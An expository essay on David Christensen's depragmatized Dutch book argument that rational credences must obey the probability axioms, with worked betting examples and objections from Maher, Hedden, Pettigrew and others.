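# Christensen's depragmatized Dutch book argument for probabilistic coherence

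## What is a Dutch book, and why is losing money not the point?

A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money for the person who takes them however things turn out. Defenders of the Dutch book argument use such bets to support a claim about rational belief, that people's degrees of confidence ought to obey the laws of probability. They point out that anyone whose degrees of confidence break those laws can lose money for certain by betting at odds that match them. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey mentioned the idea in passing in a 1926 paper, and philosophers still disagree about what he meant by it and whether it works. The main difficulty is that the argument draws a conclusion about someone's beliefs from a gambling loss, and losing money is not generally a sign of irrational belief.

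David Christensen, a philosopher at Brown University, has defended a version of the Dutch book argument that he calls "depragmatized". He uses the bets only to expose a fault that the beliefs would have even if nobody ever bet on anything.

### Credences and matching bets

Christensen's *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized* (1996) opens with dinner. He believes that he will eat Italian sausages tonight and he believes that the sun will set tonight, but he is much less sure of the sausages. Philosophers record such differences as credences: degrees of belief, given as numbers from 0 to 1, with 1 for certainty. Probabilism is the view that an ideally rational person's credences satisfy three axioms, which go back to the mathematician Kolmogorov's work of 1933. Writing Cr(A) for the person's credence in a proposition A, they are:

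- Non-negativity: Cr(A) is never below 0.
- Normalization: Cr(T) = 1 whenever T is a tautology, such as "it will rain or it will not".
- Finite additivity: if A and B cannot both be true, then Cr(A or B) = Cr(A) + Cr(B).

Credences are coherent if they satisfy the probability axioms and incoherent otherwise. This definition doesn't imply that incoherence is a fault, so the argument has to establish that it is.

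Many less obvious rules follow from these three. One forbids a higher credence in P than in "P or Q". The proposition "P or Q" is equivalent to "P, or else Q without P". Those two alternatives exclude each other, so additivity gives Cr(P or Q) = Cr(P) + Cr(Q without P). The last term cannot be negative, so Cr(P or Q) is at least as large as Cr(P). In *Dutch Book Arguments*, Pettigrew (2020) gives a similar everyday example, that nobody should be more confident that a person is taller than six feet than that the person is taller than five feet.

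To get from credences to bets, the argument pairs each credence with a price. If an agent's credence in P is r, the matching odds on P are r to (1 − r): she risks r dollars to win (1 − r). Christensen's credence of 0.75 in sausages matches odds of 3 to 1. It is often easier to think of a ticket that pays $1 if P is true and nothing otherwise. Buying the ticket for r dollars is the same bet, because she is r dollars down if P is false and (1 − r) dollars up if P is true. At that price she should be as willing to sell the ticket as to buy it, where selling means taking the r dollars now and owing somebody $1 if P turns out true. (Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti went further and defined degrees of belief by betting preferences, which Christensen thinks a mistake.)

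### The theorem and its converse

The mathematical part of the argument, the Dutch book theorem, is not in dispute. It states that if an agent's credences are incoherent, there is a set of bets, each at odds matching her credences, that together guarantee her a loss. The proof shows, for each probability axiom, how a bookie can construct such a set when her credences violate that axiom.

Two of them are very short. If her credence in some proposition is below zero, she will pay somebody to take a ticket on it off her hands, and she can get nothing back. If her credence in a tautology is less than 1, say 0.9, she will sell for 90 cents a ticket on which she is bound to pay out a dollar. (If it is more than 1, she will buy the ticket for more than it can pay.)

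A Dutch book against an agent who violates additivity takes three bets. Suppose that A and B exclude each other and that Cr(A or B) is smaller than Cr(A) + Cr(B). The bookie sells the agent a $1 ticket on A and a $1 ticket on B, and buys from her a $1 ticket on "A or B", all at her own prices. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses credences of 0.4 in A, 0.2 in B and 0.5 in "A or B", so she pays 60 cents and receives 50. The payoffs then cancel. If one of A and B is true, she collects a dollar on her ticket for it and owes a dollar on "A or B"; if neither is true, no money moves. She has in effect bought one bet for 60 cents and sold it back for 50, losing 10 cents whatever happens. If Cr(A or B) is too large instead, the bookie reverses all three trades.

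The converse theorem, which John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved independently in 1955, states that if an agent's credences are coherent, no set of bets at matching odds guarantees her a loss. An argument for coherence needs both theorems, because if coherent agents were also open to sure losses, such losses would be no reason to prefer coherence. Writers often omit the converse, leaving what Hájek, in *Dutch Book Arguments*, calls a "gaping loophole" in the argument. He compares this to pointing out that people who break a rule will eventually die without mentioning that people who keep it will too.

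The converse holds because bets at the agent's own prices have an expected value of zero. Suppose she buys a $1 ticket on A for Cr(A) dollars. By her own credences, she has a chance Cr(A) of gaining 1 − Cr(A) and a chance 1 − Cr(A) of losing Cr(A), so her expected gain is zero. When her credences are probabilities, the expected value of several bets together is the sum of their separate expected values, which is also zero. A set of bets that lost money in every case would have an expected value below zero, so no such set exists at her prices. Kemeny and Lehman had to limit the bets they allowed, for instance to finite collections, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* warns that the theorem also depends on what one counts as a "sure" loss.

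### A worked example

Christensen's standard illustration of incoherence is an agent who is more confident of P than of "P or Q". Suppose P is "it will rain tomorrow" and Q is "it will snow tomorrow", and the agent has a credence of 0.6 in P and 0.4 in "P or Q". She buys a $1 bet on P for $0.60 and sells a $1 bet on "P or Q" for $0.40. She loses at least $0.20 whatever the weather.

| Tomorrow | She collects on "rain" | She pays on "rain or snow" | Net result, prices included |
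|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, with or without snow | $1 | $1 | −$0.20 |
| Snow but no rain | $0 | $1 | −$1.20 |
| Neither | $0 | $0 | −$0.20 |

She loses at least 20 cents in every row. She could come out ahead only if the rain ticket paid and the "rain or snow" ticket did not, which is impossible. Yet the price of each bet matches one of her credences.

### Why this is poor practical advice

The example gives little reason to worry about losing money. Christensen observes that there are no clever bookies who know people's credences and can compel them to bet, and an agent who saw one coming could decline. Hájek compares the worry to avoiding Venice because only people who go to Venice can die a painful death in Venice. A sensible traveller would consider how likely such a death is and what else Venice has to offer.

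The agent above could also be offered a sure gain. Suppose somebody proposes the opposite trades, buying the rain ticket from her for $0.60 and selling her the "rain or snow" ticket for $0.40. Both prices still match her credences, but she now gains at least 20 cents whatever the weather. If the mere possibility of a sure loss were a reason to be coherent, the mere possibility of a sure gain would seem to be a reason to be incoherent.

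Some defenders have tried to rule out these escapes by imagining an agent who must post odds and accept whatever bets an opponent chooses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this approach to Jackson and Pargetter (1976) and counters it with a kind of case it traces to Kennedy and Chihara (1979) and to Adams and Rosenkrantz (1980). Suppose the agent faces a complicated statement that she knows is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood, but she has no idea which. If she posts even odds, an opponent who knows the logic can take her money for certain. If she posts 1 or 0, she has a chance of being right and losing nothing. So it may be prudent to post an extreme number, but one half may still be the reasonable credence given how little she knows, because being forced to bet does not change her evidence. The axioms also require a credence of 1 or 0 here, but probabilists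 usually reply that they are describing an ideal for agents who know all of logic, which no human does.

The remaining objection, which matters most for Christensen, is that even if incoherence reliably harmed people, the harm would not make it a mistake in reasoning. In *Clever bookies and coherent beliefs*, Christensen (1991) imagined Bayesian Thought Police who torture anyone whose credences violate the axioms. ("Bayesian" is the usual name for philosophers who model rational belief with probabilities.) Incoherence would then be unwise, and in one sense it might even be irrational, but Hájek, retelling the story, says this is surely not the sense that the probabilist cares about. The police could just as easily torture people for being coherent, and that would not make coherence a mistake in reasoning. Similarly, someone who stood to get a million pounds for believing that the moon is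 made of cheese would have an excellent motive for believing it but no evidence that it was true.

I think this is decisive against the practical reading, even if bookies were common. A bookie who makes people lose money for being incoherent gives them the same kind of reason to be coherent as a policeman who punishes incoherence, though the penalty is milder.

### The loss as a symptom

In 1991 Christensen still saw value in the argument. He proposed that the guaranteed loss matters as a symptom of an inconsistency in the agent's beliefs, and he located the fault in that inconsistency, as a logician would. The philosopher Brian Skyrms had already found a similar idea in Ramsey, who described the laws of probability as extending formal logic to partial beliefs.

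Ordinary inconsistency illustrates what Christensen had in mind. A person who flatly believes that it will rain, and disbelieves that it will rain or snow, has beliefs that cannot all be true. We can tell this without checking the weather, and the beliefs would be at fault even if they never led to a bad decision. Somebody who is more confident of rain than of rain or snow seems to be making the same mistake in degrees of confidence. But the parallel is incomplete, because a credence of 0.6 is not true or false as a flat belief is, so we cannot fault a set of credences by saying that they "cannot all be true". The bets are supposed to fill that gap by making the conflict between the credences easy to see.

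This is why it matters that the bookie in these stories knows nothing except the agent's credences. A bookie who had bribed the jockeys could take money from anybody, coherent or not, and the loss would show only that the bettor lacked information about the race. The bookie in the rain example needs just the agent's two credences, 0.6 and 0.4, and the logical fact that rain entails rain or snow. The agent has the same information and could calculate the loss herself without checking the weather. If the loss follows from her credences and logic alone, then any defect it reveals is in the credences themselves, not in how well they fit the world.

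The bookie's ignorance isn't strictly necessary, as Hájek notes. A fool or a kindly benefactor might sell the agent a Dutch book by accident. Knowing every result in advance wouldn't help a bookie make one either, because it would only help him choose bets that win given the actual results, and a Dutch book must guarantee the agent a loss whatever the results are. Stipulating that the bookie is ignorant is a convenient way to ensure that the calculation uses no outside facts.

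A loss can be "sure" in one good sense without being a symptom of inconsistency. Many philosophers hold that water could not have been anything other than H2O, so on their view a bet against "water is H2O" loses in every possible circumstance. But it was reasonable to doubt the proposition before anyone had done the chemistry, and a bookie would have needed the chemistry to exploit that doubt.

### From 1991 to 2004

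Christensen developed the argument over thirteen years. The symptom reading and the Thought Police come from his 1991 paper, in which he mainly attacked Reflection, a principle about trusting one's own future beliefs, and the betting arguments other philosophers had offered for it. In that paper he left open exactly how a credence bears on a bet.

*Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized* (1996) proposes that a credence "sanctions as fair" the bets at matching odds, meaning that, other things being equal, it justifies the agent in judging them fair. The credence need not cause her to make that judgment, and the judgment is not part of the credence. This step makes the argument "depragmatized", and most later criticism targets it.

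Patrick Maher attacked the phrase "other things being equal", and in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism* (2001), Christensen conceded that he had never said what it covered. He set out the 1996 argument in numbered premises and rebuilt it around a "simple agent", an imagined person who values only money and values each additional dollar equally. This repair appears in the 2001 paper, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy dates it to his 2004 book.

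Christensen's *Putting Logic in its Place* (2004) restated the argument and gave it a larger purpose. According to Talbott's (2005) review of the same title, the book's thesis is that deductive logic constrains rational degrees of confidence and does not directly constrain all-or-nothing beliefs. Christensen drops the traditional requirement that a rational person's all-or-nothing beliefs be consistent with one another, and requires coherent degrees of confidence instead. The case for coherence, in the fifth chapter, therefore has to support much more than it did in 1991.

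## How does Christensen argue from bad bets to defective beliefs?

Christensen thinks a Dutch book exposes an inconsistency in the agent's beliefs, whereas Ramsey and de Finetti located the inconsistency in her preferences among bets. He therefore has to deny that credences are betting preferences and explain how a bad bet can still count as evidence against a belief.

### Credences defined by bets

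On the older view, an agent's credence in P is the price at which she would be equally willing to buy or sell a $1 ticket on P. De Finetti insisted on this because he was an operationalist, someone who holds that a quantity has no meaning until we say how to measure it. If credences are prices, the agent described earlier, with credences of 0.4 in A, 0.2 in B and 0.5 in "A or B", where A and B exclude each other, puts two values on the same thing. A $1 ticket on A and a $1 ticket on B together pay exactly what a $1 ticket on "A or B" pays, but she values the pair at 60 cents and the single ticket at 50. Ramsey said that such a person breaks the laws of preference, as does someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea.

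Brad Armendt defended a later version in 1993. He thought the irrationality lies in valuing one option differently under different descriptions. In his view, it was enough for credences and preferences to correspond in uncomplicated cases, so credences did not have to be defined by preferences.

Locating the fault in how someone values bets is better than warning her that a bookie could take her money, because a person who values the same ticket at both 50 and 60 cents is inconsistent even if nobody ever offers her a bet. But it is hard to believe that inconsistent ticket valuations are what is wrong with a person who is more confident of rain than of rain or snow. They could be what is wrong only if her confidence consists of those valuations, or at least necessarily includes them.

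Christensen objects that confidence can't be only a disposition to prefer certain bets, because it also explains things that involve no choice between options. When a film character becomes more confident that a stranger is walking around his house, we expect him to become more afraid. A meteorologist's beliefs about weather systems explain why she grows more confident of rain. An athlete may perform badly because he expects to fail, and patients often improve because they are confident that they have taken an effective drug. If confidence were only a betting preference, it would be a mystery why a man's willingness to bet on an intruder rises and falls with his fear of one. The obvious explanation is that both depend on how confident he is. Ramsey tried to limit his definition to belief as a "basis of action", but the same degree of confidence affects both how a person bets and how frightened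 he is.

It also seems possible to have credences and no preferences. A person might lose interest in things until she wanted nothing, yet still look at the sky and think rain likely. If she thought rain more likely than rain or snow, she would be making a mistake. A defender of the older view could reply that she would form preferences that match her credences if she began to want things again. Christensen sees no reason to assume this, because the person's psychology might make wanting things impossible, or whatever restored her desires might destroy her beliefs.

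In *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized*, Christensen also argues that beliefs do not reduce to preferences even on functionalism, the view that a mental state counts as a particular belief because of its causes and effects. Suppose that a strong belief in P partly consists in its tendency to make the agent pay a high price for a bet on P. By the same reasoning, it partly consists in its tendency to produce a strong belief in "P or Q". Probabilists have to allow that this second tendency can fail, because telling people to be coherent would be pointless if they could not be incoherent. If a belief in P can fail to produce the right belief in "P or Q", it can presumably also fail to produce the right preference.

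A follower of de Finetti could answer that preferences are special because they determine what a person's credences are, and her other beliefs do not. That answer is consistent, but it assumes the disputed definition of credences, and the examples of fear and inference are reasons to doubt that preferences have this special role. The argument about "P or Q" is therefore persuasive only when combined with those examples.

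One could retreat to the claim that credences cause the matching preferences in ideal circumstances. Christensen asks what would make the circumstances ideal. The likely answer is that people in them value bets as they ought to, given their credences. The retreat would then rely on a link between credences and the bets people ought to think fair, which is the only link Christensen himself needs.

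Christensen has no objection to measuring credences by offering people bets. Bets can be good evidence of credences without being the same thing, just as a thermometer reading is good evidence of the temperature. But this leaves open what a credence is. Christensen suggests that we can treat credences as scientists treat other theoretical entities, which we know about through their effects. Titelbaum (2008), reviewing the 2004 book in *Mind*, complained that Christensen still hadn't given a positive account of graded belief. This matters because the rest of the argument relies on the claim that a credence of 0.6 justifies a price of 60 cents, and we can't judge that claim without some idea of what a credence of 0.6 is.

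### Sanctioning a bet as fair

Christensen replaces the definition with a relation of justification. A credence of 2/3 in P "sanctions as fair" a bet on P at odds of 2 to 1, meaning that it justifies the agent in judging the bet fair. She need not accept the bet. She may dislike risk, or be unable to spare the $200 she would have to stake against a bookmaker's $100. She may never have thought about betting on P. Her credence still bears on whether the bet is fair, much as the belief that a bridge is down bears on which road to take, even for somebody who is staying at home.

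Colin Howson and Peter Urbach, in their textbook *Scientific Reasoning*, tie credences to bets more closely than Christensen does. For them, an agent's credence in P is the price she regards as fair for a $1 ticket on P, whether or not she would be willing to trade at it. Howson and Allan Franklin argued in 1994 that an agent with incoherent credences is therefore implicitly making contradictory claims about fair odds. The agent in the rain example would be claiming that 60 cents is fair for the rain ticket and that 40 cents is fair for a ticket that pays whenever the rain ticket does. On this view the axioms of probability are just deductive logic.

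That result would be attractive because it would give the probabilist an ordinary logical contradiction. But Christensen thinks that Howson and his colleagues make the same mistake as Ramsey and de Finetti, with claims about odds in place of preferences. A person can be 60 percent confident of rain without making any claim about odds. If she does make contradictory claims about odds, they can hardly be what is wrong with her confidence in rain. In his own version, Christensen concedes that a Dutch book does not show incoherent credences to be inconsistent in any existing sense, but he thinks that it gives intuitive support for extending the idea of consistency to cover credences.

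"Sanctioning" might seem to assume what the argument is supposed to prove, because the odds Christensen pairs with each credence are the ones that expected utility theory recommends, and that theory assumes coherent credences. He answers that a person can see that 2 to 1 odds are fair for somebody who is two-thirds sure of P without knowing any of the laws of probability. She might have no idea how confidence in "P or Q" should relate to confidence in P and in Q. This seems a reasonable reply for additivity, which relates credences in several propositions, because a rule for pricing one bet at a time does not determine how the prices of different bets should fit together.

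### The 1996 argument and Maher's objection

The 1996 paper gives the argument in a paragraph of prose. Christensen later set it out in four premises:

1. If an agent's credences violate the probability axioms, some set of monetary bets at matching odds will cost her money for certain.
2. An agent's credences sanction as fair the monetary bets at matching odds.
3. If somebody can use a set of supposedly fair odds to construct bets that are sure to lose the agent money, the odds are defective.
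4. If an agent's credences sanction each of a set of odds as fair, and the set is defective, then her credences are defective.

It follows that credences are defective if they violate the axioms.

In the rain example, the agent's credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in "rain or snow" justify her in judging both ticket prices fair. Anyone can work out from those prices alone that she will lose at least 20 cents if she trades at them. So something is wrong with the prices, and therefore with the credences that justified them. The first premise is the Dutch book theorem. The second, that credences justify judging certain prices fair, is the main novelty, because other versions of the argument say that the agent would accept the bets, or that her credences consist in her attitude to them.

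Patrick Maher, a probabilist who prefers a different argument, criticized this one in 1997. He objected to the qualification that a credence justifies a bet only "other things being equal". Christensen clearly meant it to exclude people who dislike risk and people who value an extra dollar less as they get richer. But the qualification weakens the last step of the argument. If a bet is bad because other things are not equal, the credence may still be sound.

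Suppose a woman has a credence of one half that a fair coin will land heads, and somebody offers her an even bet for everything she owns. Losing would ruin her, while winning would make her only somewhat more comfortable. The bet is bad for her, but that doesn't show that her credence is wrong. Her credence justifies the bet only if other things are equal, and here they aren't. Maher's point is that Christensen hadn't shown that Dutch books are any different. Susan Vineberg also complained, in a 1998 conference paper, that the notion of sanctioning was vague.

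### The move to simple agents

Christensen accepted the criticism. He restricted the argument to simple agents, who care only about money and value every dollar the same, instead of listing the things that have to be equal.

He also removed the qualification from the definition of "sanction". A credence now sanctions odds as fair if and only if it justifies the agent in being indifferent between the two sides of a bet at those odds. On this definition, what a credence sanctions depends on what the agent values. If someone thinks a coin is fair but likes roast duck more than boiled turnips, her credence does not justify her in treating a bet on the coin that risks a duck to win a turnip as fair.

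A simple agent has no such complications. Suppose that his credence in P is 2/3, and that he can take a bet in which he wins $1 if P is true and loses $2 if it is false. Christensen thinks that he should judge the bet fair. He should say the same about the opposite side at higher stakes, where he loses $100 if P is true and gains $200 if it is false. Christensen presents this as a plausible judgment about how such a person ought to evaluate bets, and does not derive it from a theory of rational choice. The revised argument runs:

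- 1′. If an agent's credences violate the probability axioms, some set of monetary bets at matching odds will cost the agent money for certain. (This premise is unchanged.)
- 2′. A simple agent's credences sanction as fair the monetary bets at matching odds.
- 3′. Suppose that several betting odds are on offer to a simple agent at the same time. If they allow a set of bets that is logically certain to leave him with less money, that set of odds is defective.
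- 4′. If a simple agent's credences sanction each of a set of odds as fair, and the set is defective, then his credences are rationally defective.
- C′. If a simple agent's credences violate the probability axioms, they are rationally defective.

The restriction makes the third premise safer. An ordinary person might happily lose 20 cents for the fun of betting, but a simple agent cares only about money, so a sure loss of money is bad by his own standards. The restriction also answers Maher's objection. When a simple agent's odds are defective, we can't explain this by saying that he dislikes risk or needed the money for something else, so the defect must come from his credences. But C′ applies only to simple agents, who do not exist, so Christensen needs a further step to reach real people.

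### How one bet can change the value of another

The move to simple agents also repairs a flaw that Maher identified in the original fourth premise in his 1993 book *Betting on Theories*. What a person wins or pays on one bet can change what another bet is worth to her. For example, Christensen would value a roast duck quite highly, but much less if he already had one in front of him.

This can produce a sure loss even when the agent's credences are faultless. Suppose a hungry woman thinks one roast duck tonight is worth $20, and she has no use for a second duck and no way to sell it. A ticket gives her a duck if a fair coin lands heads, so $10 is a fair price for one ticket. Somebody then sells her three tickets on the same toss for $10 each. If the coin lands tails, she has lost $30. If it lands heads, she has paid $30 for three ducks that are worth $20 to her altogether. She is at least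 $10 worse off either way, even though her credence of one half in heads was right. The original fourth premise wrongly implies that this credence is defective.

A simple agent cannot get into this position. If each ticket pays $20 in cash, the third $20 is worth as much to him as the first, and he ends up $30 ahead if the coin lands heads. So if bets that his credences sanction add up to a sure loss, this kind of interference does not explain the loss. Premise 4′ still assumes that individually fair bets are fair together, an assumption Maher also questioned.

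Christensen considered a version of the argument that would cover every agent directly. The bets would pay in "utiles", units of value to the agent at the moment of payment, so the woman who already had a duck would receive something else she wanted as much. He decided against this version because readers would find its premises less obvious, and the argument relies on obvious premises.

Bets can interfere with one another for reasons unrelated to the diminishing value of ducks or dollars. Schwarz (2018), in *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument*, imagines an agent who has already placed a large bet that she will buy no more bets today. She may then refuse to buy a ticket on anything, because buying one would make her lose the large bet. He also considers a ticket on the proposition that she will buy no bets today. She may be almost certain that the proposition is true, but buying the ticket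 would make it false.

These cases apply to a simple agent as much as to anyone, because all the losses are in money, so Premise 2′ needs an exception. The easiest repair is to restrict the argument to propositions and sets of bets that the act of betting does not affect. Bets on tomorrow's weather would normally qualify. The argument would then have a small gap, since it would not cover incoherent credences about one's own betting, but it would be odd if incoherence were a fault everywhere except there.

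### What the argument does in the 2004 book

Christensen needs the argument in *Putting Logic in its Place* because he drops the traditional requirements that a rational person's all-or-nothing beliefs be consistent and that the person believe whatever follows from them. His most vivid counterexample, which Talbott retells, is about a historian who believes every statement in his new book. The historian also knows that every earlier book in the field contained errors, and he expects reviewers to find some in the new books by two more careful colleagues. Under the traditional requirements, he would have to believe that his own book contains no errors. If there were a large prize for an error-free book, he would have to expect to win it, and he might turn down a good deal on a used car because he expected to be able to afford a better one soon.

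Degrees of confidence avoid this result. Suppose the book makes 500 claims and the historian has a credence of 0.99 in each. If he treats them as independent, his credence that all of them are true should be less than 1 percent. He can be confident in each claim and still expect at least one to be false.

Logic still constrains a coherent person's degrees of belief, because the probability axioms are stated in terms of tautologies and propositions that cannot both be true. Logic determines which propositions those are. As Cresto (2008) explains in a review for *Crítica*, Christensen regards the probability calculus more as a way of applying the old deductive logic to graded beliefs than as a new logic for them. Deductive arguments therefore remain useful. If "Socrates is mortal" follows from two premises, a coherent person is at least as confident of it as she is that both premises are true.

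All of this assumes that rational credences must be coherent, and Christensen gives two arguments for that in the book's fifth chapter. One is the depragmatized Dutch book argument. The other uses representation theorems, which show that anyone whose preferences obey certain rules can be represented as having coherent credences and maximizing expected value. Here too Christensen avoids defining credences by preferences. He assumes only that an ideally rational agent would rather have a prize depend on the proposition she thinks more probable. In 2001 he had said that neither argument comes close to a knockdown proof.

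Cresto admires chapter 5 but thinks it undermines chapter 2. In chapter 2, Christensen argues that believing something in the all-or-nothing sense can't mean having a credence of 1 in it, because a person with that credence ought to be ready to bet her life on it. In chapter 5, he holds that credences justify bets at matching odds only for simple agents. Simple agents don't value their lives, so this account can't show that a credence of 1 would justify betting one's life. The objection doesn't affect the Dutch book argument, whose bets are all for money, but Christensen needs another reason for thinking that belief falls short of certainty.

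Talbott agrees that the chapter makes a strong case for coherence as a requirement on belief itself, separate from any requirement on choice, but he has doubts about the ideal. A coherent agent is certain of every logical truth, and Talbott takes this to mean that anyone who knows the definition of pi should be certain, or nearly certain, of its trillionth digit. A real person who has not looked it up does better to divide her confidence equally among the ten possible digits. Talbott thinks the case of the historian therefore counts against Christensen too. He imagines a psychologist who knows how often people make mistakes about probability but insists that his own credences are perfectly coherent.

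The psychologist is a weaker parallel than Talbott suggests, because the traditional requirements commit the historian to believing that his book is free of error, whereas coherence does not require anyone to be confident that she is coherent. Which credences she has is a question of psychology, not logic. The example of pi is harder to dismiss. Christensen replies, in the last chapter of his book, that coherence is a standard for evaluating beliefs and not a duty, so people can fall short of it through no fault of their own. Cresto reports that he compares them to people who can't shake off a superstition they recognize as irrational. But the person who spreads her confidence over the ten digits does not seem irrational even in that blameless way, because she is responding sensibly to what she knows.

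## Does the argument show a fault in the beliefs themselves?

Maher had another objection to Christensen's argument, about combining several bets. Christensen discusses it using a simple agent whose credence is 1/3 in both P and not-P. By Premise 2′, these credences justify the agent in judging about 33 cents a fair price for a $1 ticket on P, and the same for a $1 ticket on not-P. If the agent sells both tickets to a bookie, he receives about 67 cents and has to pay out a dollar whether P is true or false.

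### Are fair bets still fair together?

The agent has judged each sale fair, but he hasn't judged the pair fair, and he would be foolish to. Inferring that the pair is fair requires the package principle, the assumption that individually fair bets are also fair together. Maher argued that Christensen needs a version of this principle and can't defend it with the additivity axiom, because additivity is part of what the argument is supposed to prove.

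The package principle is close to additivity. Suppose that A and B exclude each other, and that a $1 ticket on A is fair at Cr(A) and a $1 ticket on B is fair at Cr(B). The principle then makes the pair fair at Cr(A) + Cr(B). The pair pays exactly what a $1 ticket on "A or B" pays, and that ticket is fair at Cr(A or B). So unless the same payoffs can have two fair prices, Cr(A or B) = Cr(A) + Cr(B), which is the additivity axiom.

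The usual way to value a bet is to multiply each payoff by the agent's credence in the outcome that produces it, and add the results. When the agent in the example sells the ticket on P, he gains 1/3 of a dollar if P is false and loses 2/3 if P is true. The sale is therefore worth (1/3 × 1/3) − (1/3 × 2/3) = −1/9 of a dollar to him, and so is the sale of the other ticket. Valued this way, neither bet is fair at odds matching his credences, so he is not a counterexample to the package principle. He is a counterexample only if each credence fixes the fair odds for its own proposition and does nothing more. Then each credence justifies the price of its own ticket, but nothing justifies selling both tickets. Premise 2′ allows this, because it concerns only single bets.

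Christensen replies that the fairness of the pair is not among his premises. According to Premise 4′, if a set of odds is defective, so are the credences that justified those odds. He admits that the premise's appeal depends partly on the idea that a person's beliefs ought to fit together. But he thinks people can accept that idea without having an opinion on whether probabilities add, just as a juror can expect a witness's statements to be consistent without knowing any rules of logic.

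Bets that are individually good can be bad together for reasons unrelated to credences. Hájek describes a case by Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne in which Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces, and Eve will lose her place in the Garden if she takes infinitely many of them. Whichever other pieces she takes, she is better off taking any particular piece too, yet taking them all is a disaster. This is a serious problem for Dutch books that use infinitely many bets, but not for the ones against the three axioms, which never use more than three bets.

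Christensen's reply seems right about people who have no opinion on additivity, but it is less convincing against someone who has a reason to reject additivity. Suppose a woman thinks her credence in a proposition should reflect how much evidence supports it, and she has almost no evidence about whether a sealed box contains a coin. Her credence is 1/3 that it does and 1/3 that it doesn't, and she sees no lack of fit. But she wouldn't sell both tickets for 67 cents. She would probably say that 33 cents is too little to charge for the ticket on the coin, because she isn't at all confident that the box is empty. So she disagrees with Premise 2′, and her objection doesn't involve the package principle.

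### Credences in P and in not-P

Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, develops this kind of disagreement into an objection. An agent who bets on P wins if P is true and loses if not-P is true, so he ought to consider his credence in each. If the agent with credences of 1/3 buys a $1 ticket on P at price q, the ticket is worth (1/3)(1 − q) − (1/3)q to him, which is zero when q is 1/2. He should therefore think even-money bets fair, and not bets at the matching odds of 1 to 2. In general, the fair price is:

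Cr(P) / (Cr(P) + Cr(not-P))

For a credence above zero, this equals Cr(P) only if the credences in P and not-P sum to 1. Hedden calls this requirement negation coherence. It follows from normalization and additivity, so an argument for those axioms can't assume it, but Premise 2′ seems to. Christensen thought anyone could see that odds of 2 to 1 are fair for a person who is two-thirds sure of P. We probably see this because we assume she is one-third sure of not-P. If she were also two-thirds sure of not-P, 2 to 1 would no longer look fair.

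On Hedden's rule, the agent with credences of 1/3 prices both tickets at 50 cents. If he is certain of "P or not-P", he is incoherent, but no bookie can make a Dutch book against him.

We can restate Hedden's own, more elaborate example as a race that Ann, Ben or Cal must win. An agent has a credence of 0.7 that Ann will win, 0.8 that Ann or Ben will, 0.8 that Ann or Cal will, and 0.9 that one of the three will. All her other credences are 0. She violates additivity, because 0.7 + 0 is not 0.8, and normalization, because she should be certain that one of them will win. But she will refuse any bet that costs her money if Ann wins, because she has zero credence in the outcomes in which it would pay. A Dutch book has to cost her money whoever wins, so she will never accept one.

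One could answer that a credence of 1/3 simply is a state that makes 33 cents a fair price. Hedden rejects this because it would give bets a rule that applies to no other choice. Christensen could not easily insist on it either, because he refuses to define credences by bets. One could also deny that anybody violates negation coherence. Hedden points to intuitionist logicians, who do not accept "P or not-P" as a general law and might well have credences in P and not-P that sum to less than 1.

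Wroński and Godziszewski (2017), in *The Stubborn Non-probabilist*, imagine a probabilist trying the argument on a friend who grants him everything else, including the package principle, and still escapes by this route. They prove that an agent escapes exactly when the prices given by the formula above satisfy the probability axioms. Some incoherent agents don't escape. If somebody has a credence of 1/3 in each runner, 1/2 in each pair and 1 in all three, the formula gives prices of 40 cents for a ticket on Ann, 40 cents for a ticket on Ben, and only 60 cents for a ticket on "Ann or Ben", and a bookie can exploit the difference.

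Pettigrew (2018), in *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism*, tests both ways of setting prices. If I have a credence of 0.99 in a proposition and 0.99 in its negation, matching odds would require me to pay £98 for a ticket that pays £100 if the proposition is true, which seems absurd when I am equally confident of losing. Hedden's rule does worse in another case. Dima and Esther both have a credence of 0 that it will stay dry tomorrow, but Dima has a credence of 0.01 in rain and Esther has 0.99. On Hedden's rule, both should pay any price up to the full value of a £100 ticket on rain, though Dima could surely refuse to pay £99.

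One of Pettigrew's replies is to let an incoherent agent use either method, and to count credences as irrational if they so much as permit a sure loss. His other reply is more interesting, because it accepts Hedden's rule and needs no Dutch book. He offers the agent in the race example a choice between two options:

| Winner | Option A pays | Option B pays |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 78 | 74 |
| Ben | 77 | 74 |
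| Cal | 77 | 75 |

Option A is better whoever wins. But she values it at 0.7 × 78 + 0 × 77 = 54.6 and option B at 0.8 × 74 + 0 × 75 = 59.2, so her credences lead her to choose the option that is certain to be worse. The agent with credences of 1/3 makes the same mistake. If he is certain of "P or not-P", he values a guaranteed $90 at $90, but he values an option that pays $100 if P is true and $99 if P is false at only about $66.

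Pettigrew proved that people who follow Hedden's rule avoid every such mistake only if their credences are coherent or are coherent credences all multiplied by the same fraction. An agent with credence 1/3 in P, 1/3 in not-P and 2/3 in "P or not-P" avoids them. For such agents Pettigrew returns to matching odds, arguing that Dima's case shows these odds are right when the agent gives no credence to the negation. The agent will then sell a ticket on "P or not-P" for 67 cents and lose 33 cents.

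Hedden concedes part of this in a footnote. Someone who violates additivity can get two answers from his rule, depending on whether she treats "B or C" as one outcome or two, and he suggests that this may show that her credences are irrational. He still thinks that we have to accept negation coherence without argument, just as we accept that beliefs should be consistent.

Hedden is right that Premise 2′ is too strong. A good replacement, drawn from Pettigrew's comparison, is that incoherent credences would justify a simple agent in preferring an option that leaves him poorer whatever happens. Because the agent compares just two options, this version also avoids the package principle. But it assumes that incoherent agents should value options by adding up weighted payoffs, which an opponent of additivity could still dispute.

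### Beliefs or preferences?

Even if the bets show that something is wrong with the simple agent, his beliefs may not be at fault. Susan Vineberg, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Dutch book arguments, points out that credences justify a bet only in combination with values. The bad bet therefore shows a fault in the combination. The same credences might be harmless in someone with different values. If so, we can't conclude that incoherence is a fault in everyone.

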